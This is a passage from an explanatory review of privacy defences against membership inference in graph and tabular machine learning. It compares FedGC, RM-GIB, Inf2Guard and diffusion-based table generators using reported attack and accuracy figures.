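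A GNN has too many weights for an exact match, and FedGC fixes the synthetic labels in advance. The server instead looks for a graph that keeps the mismatch small across many versions of a model. In each round:

1. The server sends the hospitals a GNN with newly initialised weights.
2. For each class, each hospital samples patients of that class and their neighbours from its transformed graph. It calculates the gradient and uploads it.
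3. The server averages the gradients for each class, weighted by the number of patients. If one hospital has 30 patients in a class and another has 10, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4.
4. The server calculates the gradients of the same GNN on the synthetic graph and measures how far they are from the averages.
5. The server adjusts the synthetic graph to reduce the difference.

Written as a formula, the server minimises

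$$\sum_{c}D\!\left(\sum_{j}\frac{n_j(c)}{n(c)}\,g_{j,c}^{\text{real}},\;g_c^{\text{synthetic}}\right)$$

where *g* is a gradient, *j* is a hospital, *c* is a class and *n* is a number of patients. The distance *D* is the mean squared difference on most datasets. On ogbn-arxiv, Yan and colleagues instead compared the directions of the gradients.

The server adjusts the synthetic features directly but calculates the synthetic links from them. A small neural network takes the features of two synthetic nodes and returns a link strength between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues introduced this because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes, while the size of the neural network stays the same. Their method condensed the 153,932 training nodes of the Reddit graph to 154.

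They matched gradients separately for each class to make the optimisation easier. They also used small samples of nodes, citing earlier research in which data were harder to reconstruct from the gradients of large batches. But anything that makes it easier to rebuild useful data from gradients can also help an attacker. If a hospital has only two patients in a class, the gradient it uploads for that class depends only on those patients and their neighbours.

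FedGC has some protection against this because the hospital computes every gradient from the same stored sample of transformed features. However many rounds the server runs, the gradients can't reveal more about the original features than the sample, links and labels do together. FedGM has no bottleneck, and each hospital condenses its graph alone. In its first stage, a few patients at one hospital can determine entire synthetic nodes. FedGC combines the hospitals' gradients before fitting the nodes, so the final release depends less on any one hospital, although the server still sees each hospital's contribution separately.

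The starting values of the synthetic features also matter for privacy. Jin and colleagues start from the features of randomly chosen real nodes, which is risky given the earlier finding that condensed images leaked heavily when they were initialised from real images. FedGC's server holds no patient's features, so it cannot start from them. *Rethinking Client-oriented Federated Graph Learning* (2025) describes a system in which data holders condense their own graphs, starting from random noise to avoid this risk.

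When the graph is finished, each hospital trains a model on it and then fine-tunes the model on its own transformed graph. Fine-tuning adapts the model to local patients, but it also trains the model directly on data about them. A hospital that let outsiders query the fine-tuned model would create a new target for membership attacks. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks on this model.

### How long it takes

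On ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, Yan and colleagues report 1.8 hours for training the labelling model, 17 minutes for the feature transformation and about 3.6 hours for 1,000 rounds of condensation. The feature transformation, which applies the bottleneck, therefore takes about 5% of the total time, and training the model that produces the pseudo-labels it depends on takes about six times as long.

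The condensation ran on two graphics cards of a 2018 model, so current hardware would be faster. The paper gives no time for the encrypted exchange, and real hospitals would also need time to send gradients over a network. Once the graph is condensed, fine-tuning a model takes only about a minute.

### Selecting a subgraph or building new links

Other methods change the graph's structure instead of encoding its features. Most of them protect links or overall properties of the graph, and several assume that the attacker already knows who is in it.

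In *Subgraph-Out-of-Subgraph*, each data holder trains only on the most useful part of its graph. *Extracting Privacy-Preserving Subgraphs in Federated Graph Learning using Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents this method for a project in which a central server hands out parts of a graph and workers improve the links by hand. The finished links are valuable, and the server may try to reconstruct them from the model updates the workers send back. The paper abbreviates this model inversion attack as MIA, which Yan and colleagues use for membership inference.

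Zhang (2024) describes the method in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms for Machine Learning on Graph-Structured Data*. A network scores each node on how much it should contribute, and the worker keeps a fixed share of the nodes, choosing those with the highest scores. The worker then removes any node left without links and trains on the rest. The training objective rewards accurate classification and penalises an estimate of the information that the smaller graph contains about the original.

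The retained nodes keep their original features. If a hospital with 1,000 patients kept 30% of them, the 700 removed would have no direct effect on later training, but the other 300 would be as exposed as in ordinary training. Publishing a random sample has the same weakness. This doesn't matter in the scenario Zhang and colleagues designed the method for, because the server supplied the nodes and already knows who the members are.

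Zhang's thesis also contains a method that replaces the links. It defends against property inference, in which an attacker uses the embedding of a whole graph to estimate a general fact about it, such as its density, the share of possible links that are present. The density of a network of business partners, for example, could reveal how actively they trade. The method encodes each node's features and samples a new set of links, which are more likely between nodes with similar codes. It then keeps only the largest connected group of nodes. The resulting graph hides the original density better, but as in *Subgraph-Out-of-Subgraph*, the remaining nodes keep their original features.

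A more recent method, from *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), trains the GNN on a synthetic graph that contains none of the original links, chosen so that the model still performs well on the original graph. It defends against an attacker who knows the nodes, their features and roughly how many links there are. The attacker queries the GNN to measure how strongly each node influences the prediction for every other node, and guesses that the pairs with the strongest influence are linked. Without the defence, this attack recovered every link in the worst case. The defence lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1%, and attackers who knew how it worked did only slightly better than those who didn't.

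This would address the part of the graph that FedGC leaves unchanged, but it would not hide members, whose identities the attacker knows from the start. Protecting links also does not necessarily protect nodes. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserved Link Prediction via Condensed Graphs* (2025) tested condensed graphs against attacks that infer links and attacks that infer node membership. HyDRO+ offered the best balance between hiding links and preserving accuracy, but no method was consistently best at hiding which nodes were members.

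## How well do bottlenecked graphs resist membership inference in experiments?

Two research groups have added an information bottleneck to a graph system and measured how well a membership attack works against it. The attacker can only query a model in the RM-GIB experiments, but sees the condensed graph itself in the FedGC experiments, which came a year later. Against both complete systems, the attack performed close to guessing on average. However, much of this protection comes from the pseudo-labels that both systems also use, especially when few nodes have labels.

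### The attack on FedGC's condensed graph

Yan and colleagues tested FedGC on five public graphs. Cora, Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv are citation networks, Flickr links images with common properties, and Reddit links posts on which the same user commented. The researchers split the two small graphs, Cora and Citeseer, among ten holders each and the three larger ones among five each, with the classes spread unevenly across holders. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

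The attacker has part of the same graph and a few labels, but none of the nodes that the holders used for training or testing. The attacker uses these data to train a two-layer GCN (the GNN introduced by Kipf and Welling) as a shadow model, along with a three-layer attack classifier. The attacker then uses the classifier against another GCN, which was trained on the released condensed graph.

| Dataset | Attack AUC without bottleneck | Attack AUC with bottleneck | Accuracy without bottleneck | Accuracy with bottleneck |
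|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.4% | 53.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
| Citeseer | 87.2% | 55.0% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 64.0% | 51.6% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| Flickr | 62.1% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| Reddit | 61.1% | 52.3% | 93.1% | 94.3% |

An attack with an AUC of 50% does no better than guessing, so the excess above 50% measures how much membership information leaks. The bottleneck removed almost nine tenths of this excess on Cora, Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv, about four fifths on Reddit and three fifths on Flickr. The AUC was also lower with the bottleneck than without it throughout the construction of the graph, which matters because the server has access to every intermediate version and could attack any of them.

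Accuracy fell only on Citeseer, by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the reported variation between runs (±1.9). The gains on Cora and Flickr are also within that variation, while those on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit are clearly larger.

The accuracy and attack figures come from different models. Each holder fine-tuned the model on its own transformed graph before measuring accuracy, but the attack used a model trained only on the condensed graph. A hospital that offers the fine-tuned model to outsiders therefore cannot rely on the attack AUC in the table. Fine-tuning improved the results, so outside researchers with no local graph should expect lower accuracy than the table shows.

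Recipients can also train other kinds of model on the condensed graph. Across five GNN architectures, average accuracy was 81.0% on Cora, 70.7% on Citeseer and 75.7% on ogbn-arxiv. Yan and colleagues ran the membership inference attack only with a GCN.

The attack tries to distinguish test nodes from nodes whose labels the holders used in training. In FedGC, the test nodes are also in the holders' graphs, where they receive pseudo-labels. As in RM-GIB's tests, a low AUC therefore means an attacker can hardly tell whose labels the holders used. It doesn't show whether an attacker could tell a hospital's patients from people who were never in its graph.

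### More holders, more leakage on Cora

Yan and colleagues also varied the number of holders. As the number grew, attack performance stayed stable on Citeseer and Flickr but rose on Cora, while the accuracy of the condensed graph fell slightly. They suggest that with more holders, each has less training data, so the condensed graph overfits it more easily.

This experiment added holders by cutting the same graph into smaller pieces, whereas a real hospital that joins a project brings its own patients, so the total amount of data grows. The result therefore suggests a problem for small holders, but not necessarily for large collaborations. Yan and colleagues propose also using pseudo-labels during condensation, but leave this to future work because it would require more communication and computation.

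### The earlier test of RM-GIB

Dai and colleagues tested RM-GIB on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Flickr. They labelled 2% of the nodes for training, except on the larger citation network Pubmed, where they labelled 0.5%. This gave about 50 labelled nodes on Cora, 42 on Citeseer, 99 on Pubmed and 1,800 on Flickr. The attacker had the complete graph and a different set of labelled nodes, the same size as the target model's, and used a GCN as the shadow model.

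The experiments compared RM-GIB with a plain GCN, with Wu and colleagues' Graph Information Bottleneck (GIB), which does not use pseudo-labels, and with a GCN retrained on pseudo-labels, which has no bottleneck. Each cell gives the attack AUC, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Plain GCN | GIB | GCN with pseudo-labels | RM-GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.6% (73.2%) | 86.6% (72.5%) | 61.6% (74.7%) | 57.4% (78.1%) |
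| Citeseer | 88.5% (72.1%) | 85.8% (71.0%) | 65.2% (73.1%) | 55.2% (73.9%) |
| Pubmed | 75.1% (79.9%) | 68.5% (78.1%) | 60.8% (79.9%) | 53.9% (81.4%) |
| Flickr | 87.9% (52.5%) | 79.9% (45.2%) | 72.9% (51.8%) | 58.2% (52.2%) |

The attack's AUC was lowest against RM-GIB on all four graphs, and RM-GIB's accuracy was higher than the plain GCN's on all but Flickr. When the attacker had only a random half of the nodes, the AUC against RM-GIB was between 55.9% and 59.5%, slightly higher than with the whole graph on every dataset except Flickr.

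Both papers also tested an older defence, adversarial regularisation, which trains a model against a simulated membership attacker. Dai and colleagues applied it to a model that the data holder keeps, and the AUC fell from 90.6% to 70.6% on Cora and from 88.5% to 60.9% on Citeseer. The AUC fell much less when Yan and colleagues applied it to the local models behind a condensed graph, from 76.4% to 72.3% on Cora and from 87.2% to 83.4% on Citeseer. This is direct evidence that a defence for models can lose most of its effect when the holder shares data instead.

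### The effect of label counts

Dai and colleagues repeated the test with more labelled nodes. The table gives the attack AUC. These are separate runs, so some figures for 2% differ slightly from those above.

| Nodes labelled | Cora: GCN | Cora: GIB | Cora: RM-GIB | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: GIB | Citeseer: RM-GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.4% | 86.6% | 56.4% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 55.2% |
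| 4% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 56.9% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 53.0% |
| 6% | 78.0% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 70.9% | 50.3% |
| 8% | 74.3% | 67.8% | 54.4% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 50.2% |

A bottleneck without pseudo-labels barely helped when 2% of the nodes had labels. On Cora, its advantage over the plain GCN grew from 2.8 to 6.5 points as the labelled share rose to 8%. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' argument that the bottleneck needs labels to learn which information is relevant.

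Adding labels reduced the attack's success more than compression did. Raising the share of labelled nodes from 2% to 8% lowered the attack's AUC on the plain GCN by 15 points on both graphs, over twice the largest effect of GIB at any label share. On Cora, the attack's AUC against RM-GIB hardly depended on the number of true labels, because RM-GIB trains on a label for every node either way.

The percentage of labelled nodes can mislead when graphs differ in size. Pubmed has nearly 20,000 nodes, so raising its labelled share from 0.5% to 2% adds about 300 labelled nodes. This reduced the attack's AUC against the plain GCN from 75.1% to 56.6%, which left little leakage for GIB to remove, and its AUC was 56.1%. Leakage also depends on more than the number of labelled nodes. Flickr had the most labelled nodes in the main test, yet its plain GCN leaked almost as much as Cora's. Flickr's classes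 are hard to predict, and the GCN classified only about half of the nodes correctly. It probably leaked this much because it learned few general patterns and fitted the individual training nodes instead.

A hospital could apply this by labelling more of its own patients before training. This would make attacks less successful on average, but it would also train the model on more people's labels.

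### How much of the protection comes from pseudo-labels?

In Dai and colleagues' main test, pseudo-labels alone reduced the AUC by 29 points on Cora, 23 on Citeseer, 14 on Pubmed and 15 on Flickr. GIB alone reduced it by 3 to 8 points. RM-GIB reduced it by more than pseudo-labels alone did, by a further 4 points on Cora, 10 on Citeseer, 7 on Pubmed and 15 on Flickr.

On Citeseer and Flickr, RM-GIB's total reduction was about 7 points larger than the sum of the reductions from GIB and pseudo-labels. Compression may therefore work better once every node has a label, as Dai and colleagues predicted. This comparison is rough because GIB and RM-GIB use different bottlenecks and GNNs. When Dai and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels from RM-GIB, both accuracy and membership privacy got worse.

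Another experiment kept RM-GIB's bottleneck in place and varied the number of unlabelled nodes that received pseudo-labels. It used a version of the Cora graph in which an adversary had altered links and features to reduce accuracy.

| Unlabelled nodes given pseudo-labels | Attack AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 10% | 63.2% | 69.8% |
| 20% | 62.0% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 71.1% |
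| 100% | 54.8% | 71.7% |

The first few pseudo-labels weakened the attack most, but the attack kept getting weaker until every node had one. A bottleneck with only a few pseudo-labels therefore still leaks considerable membership information.

Yan and colleagues tested pseudo-labels alone as a defence for a condensed graph. In this version, the holders label all their remaining nodes and condense the graph from the original features, without an encoder. The last column below gives the share of FedGC's total reduction in AUC that pseudo-labels achieved alone.

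| Dataset | Nodes with true labels | AUC, pseudo-labels only | AUC, FedGC | Share achieved by pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5% | 63.3% | 53.2% | 56% |
| Citeseer | 4% | 68.4% | 55.0% | 58% |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 54% | 60.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Flickr | 50% | 59.8% | 54.8% | 32% |
| Reddit | 66% | 57.3% | 52.3% | 43% |

Pseudo-labels accounted for more than half of the reduction on the two small graphs but less than half on the large ones. This is plausible because pseudo-labels increase Cora's training set almost twentyfold, from 140 nodes to 2,708, but less than double that of ogbn-arxiv.

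The bottleneck's effect on accuracy also depends on the baseline. Compared with a release with no defence, FedGC lost accuracy only on Citeseer. Compared with pseudo-labels alone, it lost 0.4 points on Cora, 1.2 on Citeseer and 0.4 on Flickr, and gained 2.0 on ogbn-arxiv and 0.9 on Reddit. The losses are again within the variation between runs. A hospital with few labels would therefore choose between pseudo-labels alone, which are simpler and remove roughly half of the measured leak, and FedGC, which removes most of it at about the same accuracy.

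The part of the reduction that pseudo-labels do not explain may have causes other than compression, because FedGC's encoder also replaces the original features, adds noise and averages over neighbours. In an ablation that removed one component at a time, removing the encoder strengthened the attack by far the most. Removing the pseudo-labels or the encrypted exchange of neighbour sums also strengthened it somewhat. Yan and colleagues think that both components reduce overfitting by giving the condensed graph something other than the original data to fit.

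The sweep over the compression weight γ is better evidence for compression itself, because it changes the strength of the penalty while keeping the encoder and pseudo-labels. At small γ the model overfitted and the attack was stronger than at larger γ. Compression therefore adds some protection beyond that of FedGC's other components.

### Pseudo-labels without a bottleneck

In *Graph Transductive Defense*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how well pseudo-labels alone defend against membership inference. Their method first trains a GNN on the labelled nodes and uses it to label the others. It then continues training on only the pseudo-labelled nodes, so the model fits the non-members last. The full method also softens the training labels once the loss is low, for example by replacing a label of 100% for one class with 90% and spreading the remaining 10% over the other classes.

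Half the nodes had true labels, so the leak was small from the start. The second stage of training reduced the attack's AUC from 57.1% to 48.3% on Cora and from 59.8% to 44.4% on Citeseer, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Softening the labels without the second stage reduced it only to 56.2% and 58.9%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from training on the unlabelled nodes rather than from ordinary regularisation of the labelled ones.

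However, an AUC below 50% is no better than one of exactly 50%, because it means the attack ranks non-members above members, and an attacker who noticed this could reverse the ranking. On Citeseer, the full method's AUC of 40.4% becomes 59.6% when reversed, almost the same as the 59.8% measured without any defence. The method had replaced one difference between members and non-members with another, because the model now fitted the non-members more closely.

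RM-GIB avoids this problem by training on true labels and pseudo-labels together, and its AUC stayed at about 50% or above. The result still shows that pseudo-labels do not make the two groups identical. They change which nodes the model has fitted and how closely, and the balance depends on the training schedule.

### Why accuracy can rise under compression

A GNN trained on few labels can easily fit coincidences. Each document in Cora has 1,433 word features, so if a holder has 14 labelled documents, many words will happen to occur in only one class. A classifier that relies on those words does well on the 14 documents and worse on others. The penalty adds to the training loss for each feature the encoder keeps, so the encoder tends to keep features that help with many documents. The noise has a similar effect, because the classifier receives a slightly different version of each document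 every time and can't depend on exact values. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement in accuracy to this reduction in overfitting.

Results for altered graphs support the idea that compression removes misleading information. On the original Cora graph, Dai and colleagues measured 73.1% accuracy for a GCN with a simple bottleneck and 73.2% for a plain GCN. After an adversary altered the graph to reduce overall accuracy, the GCN with the bottleneck reached 66.3%, compared with 61.9% for the plain GCN.

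Compression does not reliably raise accuracy when too few nodes are labelled. In the main test, GIB was less accurate than the plain GCN on all four graphs, by more than seven points on Flickr. GIB improved accuracy on Pubmed when 2% or more of the nodes were labelled.

FedGC's gains may also come from two effects that do not require compression. First, its encoder is trained on pseudo-labels from a jointly trained model, so each hospital's features carry some information from all the hospitals' labels. Yan and colleagues attribute the faster convergence of the version with the bottleneck to these extra labels. Second, the encoder averages each node's features over its neighbours before the later GNN does so again, which brings in information from more distant nodes.

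On ogbn-arxiv, FedGC reaches 75.8% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for a GCN trained in the ordinary way on the complete graph. FedGC without the bottleneck still reaches 73.2%, so more than a third of the advantage does not come from the bottleneck. Fine-tuning for each holder probably explains much of that share.

### When γ is too large

As γ increases, the encoder first discards chance patterns in the training data and then information that predicts the label. In FedGC, a moderate γ improved accuracy, but a large one reduced it because the penalty pushed the features towards the standard normal distribution even when this removed information useful for classification. The attack kept weakening as γ increased, so a data holder could give up some accuracy for more privacy.

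Dai and colleagues varied RM-GIB's compression weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 on the altered version of Cora. Accuracy and membership privacy both improved at first, but worsened at very large values. They attribute the decline to features that generalise poorly. An encoder with little capacity left can still fit the training labels while its predictions for other nodes deteriorate, which increases the difference between its predictions for the two groups. Poor features also produce poor pseudo-labels in the first round of training, which may weaken the second round.

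Privacy cannot keep getting worse as the penalty grows. If the penalty removed all information from the features, every node would receive practically the same prediction, and the attack would again do no better than guessing. The harmful range lies between the best setting and that extreme, and a data holder can find it only by measuring the attack's success as well as the model's accuracy.

Dai and colleagues chose the compression weight for RM-GIB by its accuracy on validation data, so they obtained the low AUCs in their tables without tuning for privacy. In FedGC, a larger γ weakened the attack further, so choosing γ by accuracy alone could give less protection than the method can provide.

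### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of FedGC or RM-GIB.

The closest independent check is *GC4NC* (Gong, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of condensation methods that have no bottleneck. *GC4NC* condensed Cora and Citeseer to the same proportions as in FedGC's main test. Its attack compares the probability that a model gives to a node's true label with the threshold that best separates training nodes from test nodes. The benchmark reports attack accuracy, which is not directly comparable with AUC.

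On Cora, the attack was right 74.9% of the time against a model trained on the whole graph, and 60.7% against a model trained on a graph condensed with GDEM, which preserves the graph's main patterns of connection instead of matching gradients. The GDEM model's own accuracy was 81.8%, slightly above that of the whole-graph model. On Citeseer, GDEM lowered the attack's accuracy from 81.8% to 70.0%. So the choice of condensation method can remove a good part of the leak without an encoder. FedGC uses gradient matching, and nobody has tested whether adding its encoder to GDEM would protect members better.

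FedGC without its bottleneck may leak more on ogbn-arxiv than other condensation methods do, which would make the bottleneck's improvement look larger. In the benchmark, Gong and colleagues found an attack accuracy of between 53% and 55% for the whole graph and every condensed version they tested. Yan and colleagues reported an AUC of 64.0% for FedGC without the bottleneck, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 60% if the attack scores were normally distributed. The two studies used different attacks, however.

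Rankings of condensation methods also differ between studies. Gong and colleagues report that GEOM, which matches the course of a model's training, had the lowest attack accuracy and the highest model accuracy on Citeseer. On the same graph, Long and colleagues found the lowest attack accuracy with GDEM. In slides for NeurIPS, Gong and Ni (2025) say that the families both methods belong to balance privacy and performance. If two groups rank the same methods differently on one graph, a single study's AUC for FedGC should be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

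## What is the evidence for tabular data?

The most direct evidence for tabular data comes from *Inf2Guard* (Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a defence tested on shopping records and hospital stays. It trains an encoder to produce features that contain as little information as possible about membership, which is a different quantity from the one the ordinary information bottleneck penalises. Other evidence on tables is less direct because it concerns synthetic data or hiding a named attribute such as sex.

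### Penalising membership instead of the record

Let *M* be 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Inf2Guard has two goals:

$$\min\; I(Z;M),\qquad \max\; I(Z;Y\mid M=1)$$

The first goal makes the features *Z* independent of membership, and the second preserves information about the members' labels. Neither goal penalises I(Z;X), so the encoder can keep any detail of the record that does not help to separate members from non-members. For a data holder who does not know what recipients will study, Noorbakhsh and colleagues suggest replacing the label in the second goal with the whole record. The encoder would then maximise I(Z;X), which an information bottleneck minimises.

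The penalties on I(Z;X) and I(Z;M) can differ greatly. An encoder that copies every record unchanged has the highest possible I(Z;X). But if the members are a random half of a population, its I(Z;M) is zero, because a copied record looks the same whichever half it came from.

The membership penalty also has a gap, as the label-copying encoder described earlier shows. If that encoder does no better than guessing on non-members and both labels are equally common, its output has the same distribution for members and non-members, so I(Z;M) is again zero. But an attacker who compares the output with the true label still gains 0.31 bits about membership. Noorbakhsh and colleagues define the attack so that the attacker has the label, but their objective and attack classifier use only the features. Closing the gap would require penalising I(Z;M|X,Y), the information about membership that the features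 add for someone who already has the record and its label.

The risk also depends on what the data holder releases. With Inf2Guard, the data holder publishes the encoder behind an interface that accepts a record and returns its features, and the attacker tries to determine whether the encoder was trained on that record. If a hospital instead published a table of its patients' features, every row would belong to a member. Inf2Guard's features contain no noise, so an attacker with access to the interface could submit a person's record and look for an exact match in the table, as with released means. The experiments do not test this attack.

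### Training against an attacker

Inf2Guard trains three networks in turn.

1. A membership classifier *g* learns to tell members from non-members by their features.
2. A label classifier *h* learns to predict the members' labels from their features.
3. The encoder *f* changes its features to raise the first classifier's cross-entropy (CE) and lower the second's.

Together, the three steps pursue the objective

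$$\max_f\;\Bigl[\lambda\,\min_g \mathrm{CE}\bigl(M,g(Z)\bigr)-(1-\lambda)\,\min_h \mathrm{CE}\bigl(Y,h(Z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the second cross-entropy covers members only. At λ = 0 the encoder ignores membership, and at λ = 1 it ignores the labels.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues derive the membership term from CLUB, an upper bound on mutual information under certain conditions. But they drop one of CLUB's two terms, which leaves a lower bound. Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026) prove this for the same expression in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*. If half the records are members and the classifier's cross-entropy is 0.95 bits, the features contain at least 0.05 bits about membership, and a better classifier might find more.

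Alsulaimawi and Liu recommend an adversary with at least as much capacity as the encoder. In Inf2Guard's test on hospital records, the encoder has about 9.1 million weights, but the adversary, a membership classifier, has 66,000. Inf2Guard also trained a new attack classifier on the finished features, but used the same small design.

### Where the non-members come from

The ordinary bottleneck needs only the data holder's own records. Inf2Guard also needs records of non-members, and the experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members. The Inf2Guard researchers split the 67,330 hospital stays in Texas100, a dataset that Shokri and colleagues also used, into equal halves of members and non-members. They used 80% of each half to train the membership classifier and kept the rest to test the attack. They split Purchase100 in the same way. That table covers 197,324 customers and shows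 which of 600 products each one bought.

A hospital could obtain non-members by holding back half of its own patients, but it would then have fewer labels to learn from. The held-back patients would still influence the encoder in step 3, and as with RM-GIB and FedGC, the experiments do not show whether an attacker could tell them from complete outsiders.

Using outsiders' records has a different drawback. If the patients have cancer and the outsiders do not, the membership classifier can succeed by recognising cancer, and the encoder has to remove signs of the disease to defeat it. A theorem in the paper gives the minimum cost for a yes-or-no label:

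$$\text{error}_{\text{members}}+\text{error}_{\text{non-members}}\;\ge\;\Delta-2RL\cdot\text{Adv}$$

Δ is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive labels, and Adv is the best attacker's advantage. *R* limits the size of the feature vectors, and *L* limits how sharply the label classifier can respond to them. If 30% of patients return to hospital but 5% of outsiders do, Δ is 0.25. If membership is then hidden perfectly, the two error rates must add up to at least 25%. With a random split of one population, Δ is close to zero, so the theorem puts almost no lower limit on the error rates.

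### Results on shopping and hospital records

The task on both tables is to predict which of 100 classes a record belongs to. Randomly guessing whether a record was in the training data would be right 50% of the time.

| λ | Purchase100: accuracy | Purchase100: attack accuracy | Texas100: accuracy | Texas100: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 68.4% | 49.9% | 70.2% |
| 0.25 | 80.9% | 60% | 49.1% | 61% |
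| 0.5 | 80% | 51% | 47% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 2% | 50% |

At λ = 0.75 the attack does no better than guessing on either table, and the model loses about four percentage points of accuracy. The paper's appendix gives both 46% and 50% for Texas100 at λ = 0.5, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

Adversarial regularisation, an older defence that Noorbakhsh and colleagues show to be a special case of Inf2Guard, limited attack accuracy to 51% on Purchase100 and 52% on Texas100. Model accuracy was 75% and 44%, lower than with Inf2Guard on both datasets. Differentially private training with a strong guarantee (ε = 0.5) limited attack accuracy to about the same level, but model accuracy fell to 40% and 11%. With a much weaker guarantee (ε = 16), model accuracy recovered to 78% and 45%, but attack accuracy rose to 66% and 59%.

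Part of the leak on Purchase100 came from the encoder's size. Without a membership penalty, shrinking the encoder from 735,000 weights to 472,000 reduced the attack's success from 68.4% to 59.3% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. On Texas100, a smaller encoder made almost no difference to the attack. Any test of a bottleneck on tabular data therefore has to keep encoder size fixed, or the effect of a change in capacity could be mistaken for an effect of compression.

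Noorbakhsh and colleagues also ran a likelihood-ratio attack, which compares a record's result with those from 16 shadow models, and plotted true-positive rates against false-positive rates. Without protection, the attack identified relatively many members at low false-positive rates, and raising λ reduced this number considerably. With differentially private training, the attack could confidently identify even fewer people than with Inf2Guard, although both defences held average attack accuracy near 50%. Inf2Guard protected members better when the researchers relaxed the privacy guarantee until the differentially private model was about as accurate as Inf2Guard's.

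This version of the attack is weaker than it could be. Its shadow models imitate the membership classifier and take the finished features as input, so the attacker never retrains the encoder. The attack could therefore miss a trace that one patient's data left in the encoder's weights.

### The bound on attack accuracy

Inf2Guard comes with a limit on the accuracy of any attack that uses only the features:

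$$\text{attack accuracy}\;\le\;1-\frac{H(M\mid Z)}{2\log_2\bigl(6/H(M\mid Z)\bigr)}$$

H(M|Z) is the uncertainty about membership, in bits, that remains after the attacker has seen the features. If half the records are members and the features contain no information about membership, H(M|Z) is 1 bit. The formula then gives an upper limit of 81% on the attack's accuracy, although no attack could exceed 50% in this case.

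The bound is loose because the last step of the proof simplifies it. The expression just before that step gives the correct 50% in this case, 56% if the features contain 0.01 bits about membership, and 68% if they contain 0.1 bits. A data holder can calculate this expression numerically and should use it instead. But both versions need a reliable upper limit on I(Z;M), and the membership classifier gives only a lower limit.

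### Synthetic tables from a compressed space

A hospital can also train a generator on its table and release artificial rows. In *FERMI*, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) attacked three generators based on diffusion, a method that adds noise to records and trains a network to remove it. TabDDPM and TabDiff apply diffusion directly to the table's columns, while TabSyn first passes each row through a variational autoencoder and applies diffusion to the resulting features.

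The attacker has the generator's weights. The attacker adds noise to each target row 500 times at each of seven levels, and each time records the network's error in removing it. The errors tend to be smaller for members. A classifier trained on ten shadow generators turns the 3,500 errors into a membership score. The table gives the share of members that the attack flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would flag 1%.

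| Table | TabDDPM | TabDiff | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions (Berka) | 26.6% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Grocery orders (Instacart) | 63.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Census records (California) | 45.6% | 20.8% | 1.0% |

Each test used only 100 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 1% means a single false alarm, and the small figures are imprecise. This imprecision is much too small to explain the gap between TabDDPM and TabSyn.

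The gap in attack success between TabDDPM and TabSyn widened when each row contained more information. Mahyar and colleagues joined every row to its parent record, for example a person to their household, and trained the generators on the wider rows. The attack's AUC against TabDDPM reached 99% on the census and grocery data and 94% on the bank data. Against TabSyn it stayed between 51% and 57%. TabSyn's synthetic rows were about as realistic as TabDDPM's, so it doesn't seem to protect members by producing worse data.

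Mahyar and colleagues suggest that TabSyn's encoder acts as a bottleneck that limits memorisation of individual rows. This is plausible because TabSyn uses a variational autoencoder, which has the same kind of Gaussian encoder and KL penalty as a variational bottleneck. But TabSyn's features must allow a decoder to rebuild the whole row, not just predict a label. They did not vary the penalty or the width of the features, so their results cannot separate the effect of compression from the effects of TabSyn's other differences.

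The attack may have missed membership leakage from TabSyn's autoencoder, which also trained on the members' rows. It measures errors in the diffusion stage and does not test how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds those rows. Mahyar and colleagues leave attacks designed for generators like TabSyn to future work.

An attacker who sees only the synthetic table is closer to the usual case of data sharing. The researchers tested such an attack against TabDDPM on the census data. They trained a substitute generator on the synthetic rows and still flagged 25% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. They did not repeat the test with TabSyn, so TabSyn's advantage is unproven for a hospital that publishes only synthetic rows.

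### Hiding an attribute or preventing reconstruction

Several other systems transform tables or similar data before sharing, but they address different attacks. Alsulaimawi and Liu combine a Gaussian encoder and a KL penalty with an adversary that tries to guess a named attribute. Each participant sends its transformed records and their utility labels to a server. Alsulaimawi and Liu mention membership inference as a threat but do not test it.

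Their experiments use images of digits, photographs of celebrities, and smartphone recordings with 561 numerical features, which are the closest of the three to tabular data. On the recordings, the extracted features predicted a person's activity with an AUC of 89%, while an adversary trying to identify which of 30 people had made a recording reached only 52%. Identifying a person is closer to membership inference than inferring their sex. But all 30 people are in the data, so the test does not show whether an attacker could distinguish them from someone who is not.

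Compression alone did little to hide the private attribute in the digits experiment. In an ablation that removed the adversarial training but kept the compressed features, the attack on the attribute reached an AUC of 89%, compared with 53% for the full method. The example is awkward, though, because the task is to predict the sum of two digits and the private attribute is whether that sum is odd, so a server that receives the sums as utility labels can work out the attribute without any attack.

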